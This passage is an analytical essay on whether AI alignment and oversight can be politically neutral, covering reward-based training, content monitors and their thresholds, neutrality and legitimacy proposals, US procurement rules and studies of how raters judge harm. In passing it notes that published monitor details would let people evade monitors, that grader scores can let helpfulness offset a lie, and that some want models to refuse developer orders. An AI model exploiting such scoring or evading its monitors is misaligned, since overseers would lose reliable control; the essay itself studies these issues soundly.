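Gabriel doubts the simple thesis because of how reinforcement learning works. In this training method, a system receives a reward *r* at each step and learns to maximise the total it can expect, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Gabriel noticed that this closely resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. A utilitarian can use welfare as the reward and needs to add little else, but the formula has no obvious place for Kant's view that certain acts are wrong whatever they achieve.

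An engineer might encode the rule "never lie" by subtracting 10 points for each lie, but the system will then lie whenever it gains more than 10 points by doing so. A penalty of 1,000 points stops nearly all such trades. Kant would still forbid telling one lie today to prevent two tomorrow, but the system will do it (unless the discount factor γ is very low) because losing 1,000 points is better than losing 2,000.

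The best reply in defence of the separation view is that Gabriel found a weakness in one common method, and engineers can repair it. They can make the system maximise its reward only among courses of action that involve no lies. This works in theory, but a system can rarely predict with certainty what a course of action will involve, and a strict ban on any risk of lying would prevent it from saying anything. Someone has to choose an acceptable risk, and the choice between 1% and 0.01% is partly a moral one. Human Kantians face the same difficulty, however, so it is not specific to the machinery.

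Gabriel was writing in 2020, before companies trained chatbots on written documents. A model that has learned from a text containing "never lie" can recognise a lie and refuse to tell it without anyone setting a numerical penalty for each lie. It can also write a competent Kantian or utilitarian answer on request. The worry that some moral theories cannot be built into a model is therefore much weaker now.

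Some of the argument still applies, because constitutional AI and deliberative alignment both use reinforcement learning on a grader's score. If the grader gives one overall mark out of 10, a very helpful answer with a small lie might get an 8, while an honest but unhelpful answer gets a 5. The scores once again let helpfulness make up for a lie, at a rate nobody wrote down. The company can restore the absolute rule for single answers by telling the grader to give zero to any answer that contains a lie. Only experiments can show whether the model will follow that rule in new situations.

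Moral theories also don't match political parties closely. Socialists and conservatives both hold absolute prohibitions, on torture or abortion for example, and both defend some taxes by pointing to their results. The clearest exception may be the libertarian who treats property rights as a limit on what anyone may do for the general good. If training did turn absolute limits into considerations that can be outweighed, it would disadvantage that libertarian more than a politician who already weighs harms against benefits.

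### Values that need different methods

Grietzer makes a more general objection to content indifference. In programming, a function's type signature states what kind of input it accepts. A function that takes a number, for example, cannot use a paragraph. Grietzer suggests that values may have something like type signatures too, so that a goal that is easy to teach with one training method or format may be highly unnatural in another. He grants that a fully general method is logically possible, perhaps one that reads goals from people's brains, but finds it equally plausible that values differ in this way.

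The monitor from the phone example shows how such a difference could matter politically. Suppose one party wants the same threshold for everybody, and another wants refusals to fall equally on demonstrators and lobbyists. Software that checks one message at a time can apply the same threshold to everybody, but it can't detect whether refusals fall unequally, because that takes records of many messages and some knowledge of who sent them. A company that builds only the message-by-message version has made neutrality of treatment easier to achieve than neutrality of effect, perhaps without anyone discussing which is better.

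Defenders of separation can answer by developing more methods. On Grietzer's own account, values that are hard to reach by one method may be easy to reach by another, so a large collection of methods might serve every position even if no single method did. This answer is good in principle, but somebody has to pay for each method, and the first ones will probably suit the values of the people paying.

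Grietzer's other argument is about timing. Early AI systems will affect the economy and the opinions of the people who later choose values for AI. A society that has spent ten years asking one company's chatbot about politics will make that choice with opinions the chatbot has already influenced. People could still choose later, just as voters can regulate the newspapers and schools that shape their views, but they may lose something by waiting.

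### Competing ideas of alignment

Engineers must decide which problem to solve before they choose a method. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguishes three concepts of AI alignment in the research literature. It argues that realistic work can promote alignment in one sense and be counterproductive in another. These tensions come from disagreements about which threats matter and about methods and values. The philosopher Leonard Dung also finds differences over methods and values within alignment research.

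A model that accepts every correction from its developer, for example, reassures people who fear that AI systems will escape human control, but alarms people who fear that whoever controls AI will use it to dominate everyone else. The second group may want a model that refuses some of its developer's orders. Work on perfect obedience could therefore reduce the risk of a runaway system while making AI more useful to a tyrant.

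On the separation view, this is a dispute about aims. Society can decide which danger to prioritize, and engineers can then build for it, probably with many of the same tools whichever it chooses, since a method that teaches a model to obey an order can usually teach it to refuse one. This answer is consistent with the claim that methods are reusable, but not with the claim that the value questions can wait, because somebody has to rank the dangers before the research starts.

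The ICML paper recommends that researchers state the non-technical commitments behind their idea of alignment, and that they distinguish alignment as an ideal from the "alignment proxies" they use in experiments. If a laboratory did this, a socialist and a conservative could both see which danger it ranked first and object before it built anything.

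## Approximating neutrality, or seeking legitimacy instead

Many people accept that AI oversight infrastructure will never be perfectly neutral but want to build it anyway. Some try to make it as neutral as possible. Others think the goal should be legitimacy rather than neutrality, so they ask who authorised the infrastructure, how people can challenge its decisions and who is accountable for them.

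### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for the claim in their title, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. Some are philosophical objections like those of Raz and Iwasa. They add that moderate views are also a political position, so the centre is not neutral. They also point out that a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so one that is balanced on average will still give some slanted answers.

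They still want developers to aim for neutrality. They cite Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree" and describe eight techniques for getting closer to it.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | The user gets no help |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts instead of an answer | The choice of facts can still hint at a view |
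| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Answering alike whoever asks | No tailoring to the user |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own leaning | Users hear fewer opposing views |
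| One system | System transparency | Publishing the system's known biases | The biases remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different leanings | Users have to find out which leans where |

The list is about chatbot answers, but parts of it also apply to the systems around the chatbot. Developers can use monitors such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard to make a chatbot refuse certain requests. Fisher and colleagues think developers could adapt these tools to political questions, though it is hard to score political bias with them and to set a suitable threshold. Fisher and colleagues also warn that refusing only one side's requests makes the whole system biased.

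Uniform neutrality is probably the most useful item for an auditor. It requires M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the system M should respond to a message x in about the same way whether the background facts are K or L. An auditor could send the question about phone tracking from two accounts, one with a history of asking about climate marches and the other about anti-abortion marches, and compare the monitor's scores. But even scores that are about the same may fall on opposite sides of the threshold for flagging. If the scores are 0.71 and 0.69 and the threshold is 0.7, the monitor flags only one of the two users.

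Comparing degrees of neutrality also requires specifying which kind of neutrality is being measured. A monitor that applies one threshold to everybody is closer to neutrality of treatment, while one that flags demonstrators and lobbyists equally often is closer to neutrality of effect, so neither is simply "more neutral".

Fisher and her colleagues faced a similar choice when they tested several chatbots that were current in early 2025. They had to choose the right technique for each kind of question, such as refusing harmful requests and presenting several viewpoints on matters of opinion, and they call these choices subjective. By that standard, OpenAI's GPT-4o did well, presenting several views on 99.3% of the political opinion questions, while the Chinese model R1 took a side on about 21%. Someone who thinks chatbots should stay out of politics would have counted those GPT-4o answers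 as failures. The researchers suggest that extra filters around closed models like GPT-4o may partly explain such gaps. If so, a monitor can change how neutral a chatbot appears.

The last technique, diversity, works better for opinions than for oversight. People can pick a chatbot whose politics they like, as they pick a newspaper. But if they could pick a monitor that took no action on requests for help with making a bomb, their neighbours would bear the risk without having chosen the monitor.

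### Credible neutrality

In *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. By a mechanism he means a procedure that turns many people's inputs into a decision they care about, such as an election or an auction. Credible neutrality requires more than fairness, because a mechanism can be fair without anyone being able to tell.

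For example, a website could hide any post that five people flag, or any post that its moderators judge to be prejudiced against blue-eyed people. Buterin considers only the first rule credibly neutral, although he also dislikes the prejudice. He argues that people will keep using a shared system only if they can see that it is fair and that everyone else sees this too, because otherwise they expect the others to leave.

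He gives four rules for building such a mechanism:

1. Don't write specific people or outcomes into it.
2. Publish the rules, and let anyone check that the mechanism follows them.
3. Keep it simple.
4. Don't change it too often.

The third rule makes it harder to hide favouritism. The designer of a mechanism with fifty interacting settings can probably find a combination that produces almost any result, but with one or two settings they have far fewer results to choose from. The fourth rule stops a designer from adjusting the mechanism whenever they learn more about where their friends and enemies stand.

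An AI monitor does badly on all four. Its list of forbidden categories is a list of specific outcomes, and it has far more than fifty parameters. If the company published every detail, people could use them to evade the monitor, and the company would then have to change it. The rules around the monitor could do much better. For instance, the company could make short promises that name nobody, such as to apply one list to every account, including those of governments and its own staff, and to announce every new category 30 days in advance.

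A rule that everyone can see is neutral may still affect groups unequally. Suppose the website that hides posts after five flags has 1,000 active members of one party and 100 of another, and each member has a 1% chance of flagging any given post by the other side. A post by the smaller party has about a 97% chance of being hidden, while a post by the larger party has less than a 1% chance. Credible neutrality therefore means only that people can verify that a rule treats everyone the same, so a small party has good reason to want something more.

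Buterin accepts that "neutrality is never total", and he criticises people who would rather have no mechanism than an imperfectly neutral one. He adds that a mechanism also has to work, noting that patents are credibly neutral because any inventor can apply, yet many people think they are terrible. When no neutral solution exists, he would accept a less neutral one with safeguards, such as a time limit or an easy way to leave. An oversight body could set a time limit by letting each new forbidden category expire after a year unless the body publicly renewed it.

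### Approval from each side

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes settling the question of neutrality by asking people. He first rejects one version of neutrality of effect, in which a chatbot never changes anyone's vote. A developer could train a chatbot this way, but it would have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade somebody.

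Stray's own standard is "maximum equal approval". On a controversial question, the chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on every side. People don't have to agree with the answer. Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, under which editors try to describe a dispute so that all the main participants accept the description of their own position.

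Stray wrote about answers, but the same survey could compare designs for a monitor. For example, a company could ask people, including supporters and opponents of stricter policing, whether each design treats their side fairly.

| Design | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average | Approval that both sides reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
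| Third | 75% | 70% | 72.5% | 70% |

If only the first two designs are available, Stray's test picks the second, because the first gains its extra approval at the opponents' expense. In a simple headcount, the two designs tie if the sides are equally large, but if supporters of stricter policing make up 70% of the population, the first wins with 68% approval overall (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40) to the second's 60%. Stray gives each side the same weight whatever its size. He thinks that people with opposing views deserve equal respect, though he doesn't think that all views are equally good.

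The test is ambiguous about the third design. If approval has to be exactly equal, the company must reject this design in favour of the second, which both sides like less. But elsewhere in the essay, Stray describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, and by that standard the third design is better. This reading is more sensible for oversight, since it would be odd to give everyone a worse monitor to close a five-point gap.

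Somebody also has to choose which groups count as the sides. Suppose 1,000 people support stricter policing and 1,000 oppose it, and each group includes 200 immigrants who fear any contact with the police. The second design has 600 approvals in each group. If no immigrant approves of it, those 600 come from the other 800 people, so 75% of non-immigrants approve and no immigrants do. The company would call the design fair if it grouped people by their views on policing, and very unfair if it grouped them by immigration status.

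The survey represents people on neither side even less well. It leaves out anyone who has no opinion on policing but wants the company to stop keeping logs, so a design could pass even if all of them hated it.

Stray admits that choosing the groups is a vulnerability in his proposal and may be its hardest part. Software can help, as on the social network X, which infers the sides in a dispute from how users rate notes on one another's posts. But he thinks that only three to five groups may be practical to consider, and that someone could cheat by making a fringe position look popular. He would include positions that many people hold, or that have consequences for many people. That rule leaves room for argument about monitors, because some people will object to any monitor that works. Few would insist on surveying fraudsters about a fraud monitor, but a company that excludes "people who evade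 the police" from its survey may also exclude protesters.

Intense disagreement could leave even the best design with little support. Stray mentions research showing that people on both sides of a bitter dispute see even careful news reports as biased, and he imagines a question on which the best answer gets only 20% approval from each side. (Voting theorists use "neutrality" in a narrower sense, for a rule that treats all the options alike.)

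### A government defines neutrality

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that defines neutrality for the large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that US agencies buy. Agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", includes accuracy about history and science and honesty about uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", models must not slant their responses towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

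The order devotes more text to DEI than to any other ideology. Its description of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, but also "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor that breaks the contract and fails to fix the problem must pay for its model's removal.

Officials have since reworded the rule several times.

| Date | Document | Treatment of ideology |
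|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive order | Names DEI as an ideological dogma |
| December 2025 | Guidance from the White House budget office | Repeats the principle without naming DEI |
| March 2026 | Draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies | Names DEI again |
| October 2026 | Final GSA clause | Drops the ban on partisan judgments, but allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |

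The December guidance, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also covers oversight infrastructure. Agencies that want extra assurance may ask a vendor what kinds of output its safety filters block and whether it changed its model to comply with another country's rules. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of matching prompts on political topics. The guidance lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

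The March draft of GSA's AI contract clause referred to DEI, as quoted in the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). After two rounds of public comment, GSA asked instead for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA kept the right to test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and it can suspend a model at any time. Vendors have seven days to report any major change that makes a model more biased or weakens its safety guardrails. GSA planned to add the clause to a large set of standing contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

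*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon went back to the original order in a memo of October 20, 2026. The memo gave Pentagon buyers template contract language for enforcing the two principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory.

In the order's first section, the government defends its policy by saying that it is acting as a customer. It says it should hesitate to regulate models that private buyers use, but has a duty not to spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and another model that would not celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their instructions to the model, its specification and their test results,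 which resembles what Fisher and her colleagues call system transparency.

Fisher and colleagues report that most models of the time leaned liberal, so a defender of the order could add that even a rule naming no ideology would have caught mostly liberal bias. This is a fair point, but it also suggests that the order did not need to name an ideology. A test for uniform neutrality would catch both a model that celebrates every race but one and a model with the opposite prejudice.

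Critics object first to the vagueness of the GSA clause. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, collected reactions to the final version. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the government to test for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could declare some content ideological and refuse to work with the companies whose models produce it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter final clause left less room for political misuse than the drafts had, though still some. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had objected to the summer draft, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

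Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the goal of unbiased AI but doubts that the government will pursue it evenly. Under the December guidance, vendors test their own models and receive the complaints about them, and agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation and others had warned the budget office that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeated conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points from Holocaust deniers. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is a party to that dispute, but if this account is right, agencies have not applied the rule equally to all models.

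The order does poorly on neutrality of aim. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said at the signing that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order also breaks Buterin's first rule by naming a specific ideology. The December wording is much closer to something a socialist and a conservative could both sign, but officials still decide what counts as a dogma.

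### Legitimacy in place of neutrality

Since officials, companies or survey designers will always have to make such decisions, some writers would rather ask what gives them the right to make them. On this view, oversight should meet three conditions, whichever side its rules favour. People with a recognised right to decide should authorise it. The people it affects should be able to contest it, with some chance of changing the result. Someone identifiable should have to explain its decisions and face consequences for bad ones.

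LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches a similar position from economics. Economists call someone who delegates a task the "principal" and whoever carries it out the "agent". A homeowner who hires a builder may get a bad result because the contract specified the wrong thing, or because the homeowner cannot see what the builder is doing. LaCroix treats an AI system as the agent and adds that trouble can also arise because the system's many principals, including the company that built it and the people it affects, want different things.

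A system can therefore pass two tests and fail the third. The monitor might flag exactly what the company asked it to flag, and auditors might be able to inspect every score, but the protester with the phone question still has no say. LaCroix concludes that engineers cannot solve alignment once and for all. Institutions have to keep managing it by deciding how to set objectives, how to evaluate systems, and how affected communities can challenge those decisions.

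A defender of separation could reply that the third problem just restates the argument about values, and that engineers can still work on the other two. LaCroix answers that the problems interact. In predictive policing, where software uses past arrests to forecast crime, biased arrest records distort the objective and make the distortion hard to see. The communities that suffer most from the errors have the least power to correct them. The example shows that a technical choice about data can weaken people's ability to object, though it does not show which institution should hear their objections.

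Automation may weaken that ability further. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and instead rely heavily on people's preferences. They warn that as developers replace human judges with AI models, they may remove other ways to contest a system's values. When two human labellers disagree about the phone question, the company has a sign that the rule is controversial and can ask them why. If one AI model labels every message, the company may never learn of the disagreement. A company could avoid this by keeping some human labellers and publishing the cases where they disagree.

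Agonists, a school of democratic theorists, are less hopeful that discussion will produce agreement. According to Stray, the agonist Chantal Mouffe thinks political factions have incompatible values and goals. Democracy needs them to treat each other as adversaries to compete against, not enemies to destroy. Excluding a faction, even a repugnant one, risks a collapse into "brute power politics".

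Stray uses this idea to support including every significant side in an answer. It also suggests a more combative approach to oversight, in which a company says openly that a threshold of 0.7 favours public order over protesters' privacy and lets the losers campaign for 0.8. If the conflict is permanent, calling the threshold a technical setting hides one side's victory. Stray's survey looks for a design that both sides can accept today, but an agonist might accept a lopsided one as long as the losing side has a real chance to replace it.

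The US procurement order fares more unevenly under these standards than under neutrality. An elected president issued it, anyone can read it, and GSA took public comments on its clause and changed the wording. The budget office's guidance has an expiry date. But a user's complaint about a biased answer may reach only the vendor, and a vendor can hardly contest a test for "other factors determined by the Government". Opponents can therefore regard the order as a partisan rule made by a legitimate authority and still object to how officials enforce it.

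### Whether legitimacy is any less contested

People disagree about legitimacy too. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court ended a ninety-year-old arrangement under which Congress could protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reads the decision as an attempt to make government easier to hold to account, since voters now know whom to blame. Someone who values expertise can see the same decision as putting technical judgments at the mercy of whoever wins the next election. Both are appealing to legitimacy, and they would want different people to run an office that tests AI models. (Some proposals would give that work to independent evaluators instead.)

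The three conditions can also conflict. Caputo describes how the US government took three years to change one number in its limit for fine particles in the air. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Each step let people object or required officials to give reasons, but together the steps made the system slower and harder to understand. If an oversight body treated every new forbidden category this way, its decisions would be contestable in principle, but only organisations with lawyers could follow what it was doing.

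Legitimacy still has a practical advantage, because parts of it are easier to check. People can find out whether the company tells users why it flagged them, whether users can appeal, and how often appeals succeed, all without a baseline or a theory of fairness. If 1,000 users appeal and none wins, people of any party can see that something may be wrong. They can also agree that a secret list with no appeals is illegitimate, even if they never agree on the ideal procedure.

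Legitimacy cannot fully replace neutrality. Suppose an elected government orders a company to use its AI monitor to flag plans for opposition rallies, and parliament approves the order after a public debate. The order has authority, and voters know whom to blame for it. But the monitor will make it harder for the opposition to organise, and so to win the next election and repeal the order. To keep the order contestable, somebody has to stop the government from using the monitor against its challengers, which means opposition rallies must be treated the same way as the government's own. People who prefer legitimacy therefore still need some neutrality of treatment, at least in the rules that let the losers of an election compete again.

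## Whether a monitor or a safety test can avoid taking sides

A monitor can miss a harmful message or flag a harmless one. A safety test can likewise pass a dangerous model or fail a safe one. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, so somebody has to choose the balance. Philosophers of science have argued since about 1950 over whether a scientist can make such a choice without making a moral judgment.

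### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, where the two errors do different harm. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk brings values into the core of scientific work. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

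Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People want much stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. Statisticians also decide how much evidence to require when they choose a significance level. At the common 5% level, as Rudner explained it, they accept being wrong one time in twenty.

The argument also applies to AI. If testers send a chatbot 300 requests for help with fraud, a chatbot that complies with 1% of such requests would still refuse all 300 about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. That risk of missing the problem may be acceptable when the requests are for rude limericks, but few people would accept it when they are for help making nerve gas.

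### A worked example

Suppose a company's monitor checks 1,000,000 chatbot sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The company is considering two thresholds.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions caught | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 10 | 40 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions that are harmful | 0.9% | 5.7% |

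If a missed harm is *h* times as bad as a false alarm, the errors under setting A are together as bad as 10*h* + 10,000 false alarms, and those under setting B are as bad as 40*h* + 1,000. A is better only if 30*h* is more than 9,000, so *h* must be more than 300. If *h* is below about 17, the company would do better to switch the monitor off.

The company cannot work out *h* from the monitor's accuracy. Someone who mainly fears crime might put it at 1,000, and someone who mainly fears surveillance might put it at 50. These two people can agree on every number in the table and still choose different settings.

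The value of *h* also depends on what happens after a flag, since a false alarm does more damage if it leads to a call to the police than if it leads to a refusal. The company has to decide the threshold and the response together, even though the two-part picture of alignment seems to place the threshold with the machinery and the response with the values.

The totals can also hide an uneven split of false alarms between groups of users. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and setting A produces false alarms in 1.5% of one group's sessions and 0.5% of the other's. The average is still 1%, but the first group gets about 7,500 of the 10,000 false alarms. The company applied the same threshold to everyone, so an auditor who checks only the threshold or only the average will miss the difference.

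### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should instead say how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet to pet monkeys. The evidence that it is safe might be strong enough for the monkeys but too weak for the children. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them, but both can use a probability.

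A company could build a monitor this way without its engineers having to take a view on the value of *h*. They would first have to calibrate the score, so that about 2 in every 100 messages with a score of 0.02 are harmful. Each customer would then choose a value for *h* and flag any message whose probability of harm is above 1 / (1 + *h*). A customer who sets *h* at 300 would flag anything above about 0.3%, and one who sets it at 19 would flag anything above 5%.

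This works when each customer lives with the results of their own choice, as Jeffrey's doctor and vet do. It works less well when people disagree about how to handle the same message. A protester and a police chief may both accept that a question about phone tracking has a 2% chance of coming from a violent criminal, but the chatbot can't both answer and refuse. Jeffrey's proposal moves the value judgment from the engineer to whoever sets the threshold. That helps people know whom to argue with, but the monitor still acts on one side's judgment.

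Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. But he considered the objection one of the most serious to his view, and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

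### Choices that come before the probability

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take inductive risks before they have a result to report, when they choose a method, describe the data and interpret it. People who see only the final result cannot weigh those earlier risks for themselves.

Her most striking case is a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed it to rats for two years and published the results in 1978. Pathologists later re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers twice, first for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and then for the paper industry. The number of livers reported to have tumours varied across the three examinations, even though the slides were the same.

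| Daily dose (nanograms per kg) | Dow, 1978 | For the EPA, 1980 | For the paper industry, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The seven pathologists on the 1990 team used a newer classification system meant to make the job clearer, but they still disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as a tumour will make dioxin look more dangerous, which protects the public but may cost industry money needlessly. Counting none of them will make dioxin look safer, which saves industry money but may put the public at risk. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

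Pathologists who did not know the dose would treat doubtful growths alike in every group, and Douglas supports such blinding in general. But it could not fully work here because the higher doses had left other visible damage in the livers, which could reveal the dose.

Labellers who prepare training data for a monitor are in much the same position as the pathologists. If they mark every doubtful message as harmful, the monitor will learn to give such messages higher scores. Calibration won't correct this, because engineers calibrate the scores against the same labels. The probability Jeffrey wanted to hand over would already include the labellers' view of which mistake is worse.

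Douglas's argument has limits that matter for oversight. She thinks values should affect only how people handle doubt and cannot count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be safe, for example, is no reason to believe that it is. All three readings of the slides also showed significantly more tumours in rats given the two highest doses than in rats given none, so the claim that large doses cause tumours did not depend on who read the slides.

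Better tests also leave less doubt. Douglas points out that changing a significance level only trades one kind of error for the other, while a larger or more accurate study can reduce both. Reducing both was expensive for dioxin, because a two-year study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, but testing a chatbot costs much less. If testers send 3,000 requests instead of 300, a chatbot that complies 1% of the time has practically no chance of refusing every one.

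### Mixed claims

In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung applies this debate to experiments on AI systems. Dung assumes that arguments like Douglas's are sound and concludes that alignment research depends on values more than other sciences do, calling it "strongly value-laden".

Part of the reason is inductive risk. The field is young, its methods are unsettled, and its results affect which models companies release and how governments regulate them. Judging a misaligned system to be aligned could do a great deal of harm, while the opposite error could keep a useful product from people.

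The other part is the idea of a mixed claim, which Dung takes from the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's work on the science of wellbeing. A mixed claim is an empirical claim in which at least one term already contains a value judgment. "This training method makes a chatbot less harmful" is a mixed claim, because researchers can test it only after somebody has decided what counts as harm. They can test "this training method makes a chatbot's answers shorter" without any such decision.

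Mixed claims can affect conclusions about the methods themselves. Dung imagines someone who thinks that long, careful answers help people more than they realise, because such answers take effort to read. By that person's standard, training on people's choices teaches a model to give popular but less helpful answers. People who accept that standard and people who reject it would then disagree about whether the method works, which sounds like a purely technical question.

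One reply is that the researchers claim only that if "helpful" means what the raters chose, then the method made the model more helpful. A reader who rejects that definition can still accept this conditional claim. Dung connects this reply with the philosopher Gregor Betz, who has defended the ideal of value-free science by suggesting that scientists put their uncertain assumptions and values into the "if" part of their claims.

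Dung's answer is mostly about what researchers do. None of the experimental papers Dung uses as examples identifies an assumption as ethical in its abstract, or presents its conclusions as depending on an ethical assumption. One well-known paper on training with human feedback says that it leaves "helpful" and "harmless" to the raters' judgment, but it does not present its main results as conditional on that judgment. Dung admits that only a full review of the field could show how common this is. The criticism may also not apply to some alignment research, such as work on the inner workings of very simple models.

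Dung adds that if researchers listed every assumption, readers would have too many conditions to keep track of, and that deciding which ones to list would itself take a value judgment. Dung still recommends making claims conditional on the most important disputed assumptions, along with outside scrutiny, for example by panels of ordinary citizens.

This answer shows that researchers often fail to state their values, which they could correct, but not that a conditional safety test is impossible. Evaluators could report that a model complied with 2% of harmful requests under one definition of "harmful" and 6% under another, and a socialist and a conservative could both accept the report. A monitor can also apply each definition, but it must then either flag a message or let it through. A safety test can therefore come closer than a monitor to avoiding sides, at least until somebody sets a pass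 mark.

### How people's judgments of harm differ

Mixed claims would cause little trouble in practice if nearly everyone agreed about what is harmful. Several recent experiments have measured how much people disagree.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The researchers chose many borderline requests. Liberal, male and more educated people tended to give lower ratings, while people who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ones. But personal traits, including politics, accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the requests themselves, such as a danger to children, accounted for about 27%.

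This is fairly good news for anyone who wants a shared monitor, because it suggests that a rater's party is a weak predictor of how harmful they will find a typical request, even when the requests are borderline. But the study was small, and the requests covered many subjects besides politics.

Political differences among raters are easier to see when the subject is political. For *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), raters of different parties judged the same comments about LGBTQ+ people under the same instructions. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans. The gap remained when the researchers reduced the labels to two, hopeful speech and everything else.

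A small average difference can also hide complete disagreement about one item. *Just a strange pic* (2025) describes a study of how people judge the safety of AI-generated images. For one image whose prompt involved the n-word, every Black annotator chose "safe" and everyone else chose "unsafe". The study also found that annotators imagine different people when they judge harm to "others", because the usual instructions don't specify who the others are. Clearer instructions would remove some of this confusion, but whoever writes them has to decide whose harm counts.

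The largest of these studies, *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026), used judgments from 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. It compared people who had seen the same comments and adjusted for age, education and politics. Women wanted a comment removed 33% of the time and men 30%. Asian participants wanted removal 39% of the time and Black participants 35%, while white participants had the lowest rate of any racial group.

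Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by different teams. In each run, they drew a team of 20 from the participants, and one team member who had rated a comment decided whether it stayed up. They measured how much this moderation reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With a team that matched the US population, the reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With a team that matched what is known about Reddit's moderators, who are mostly men, it was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

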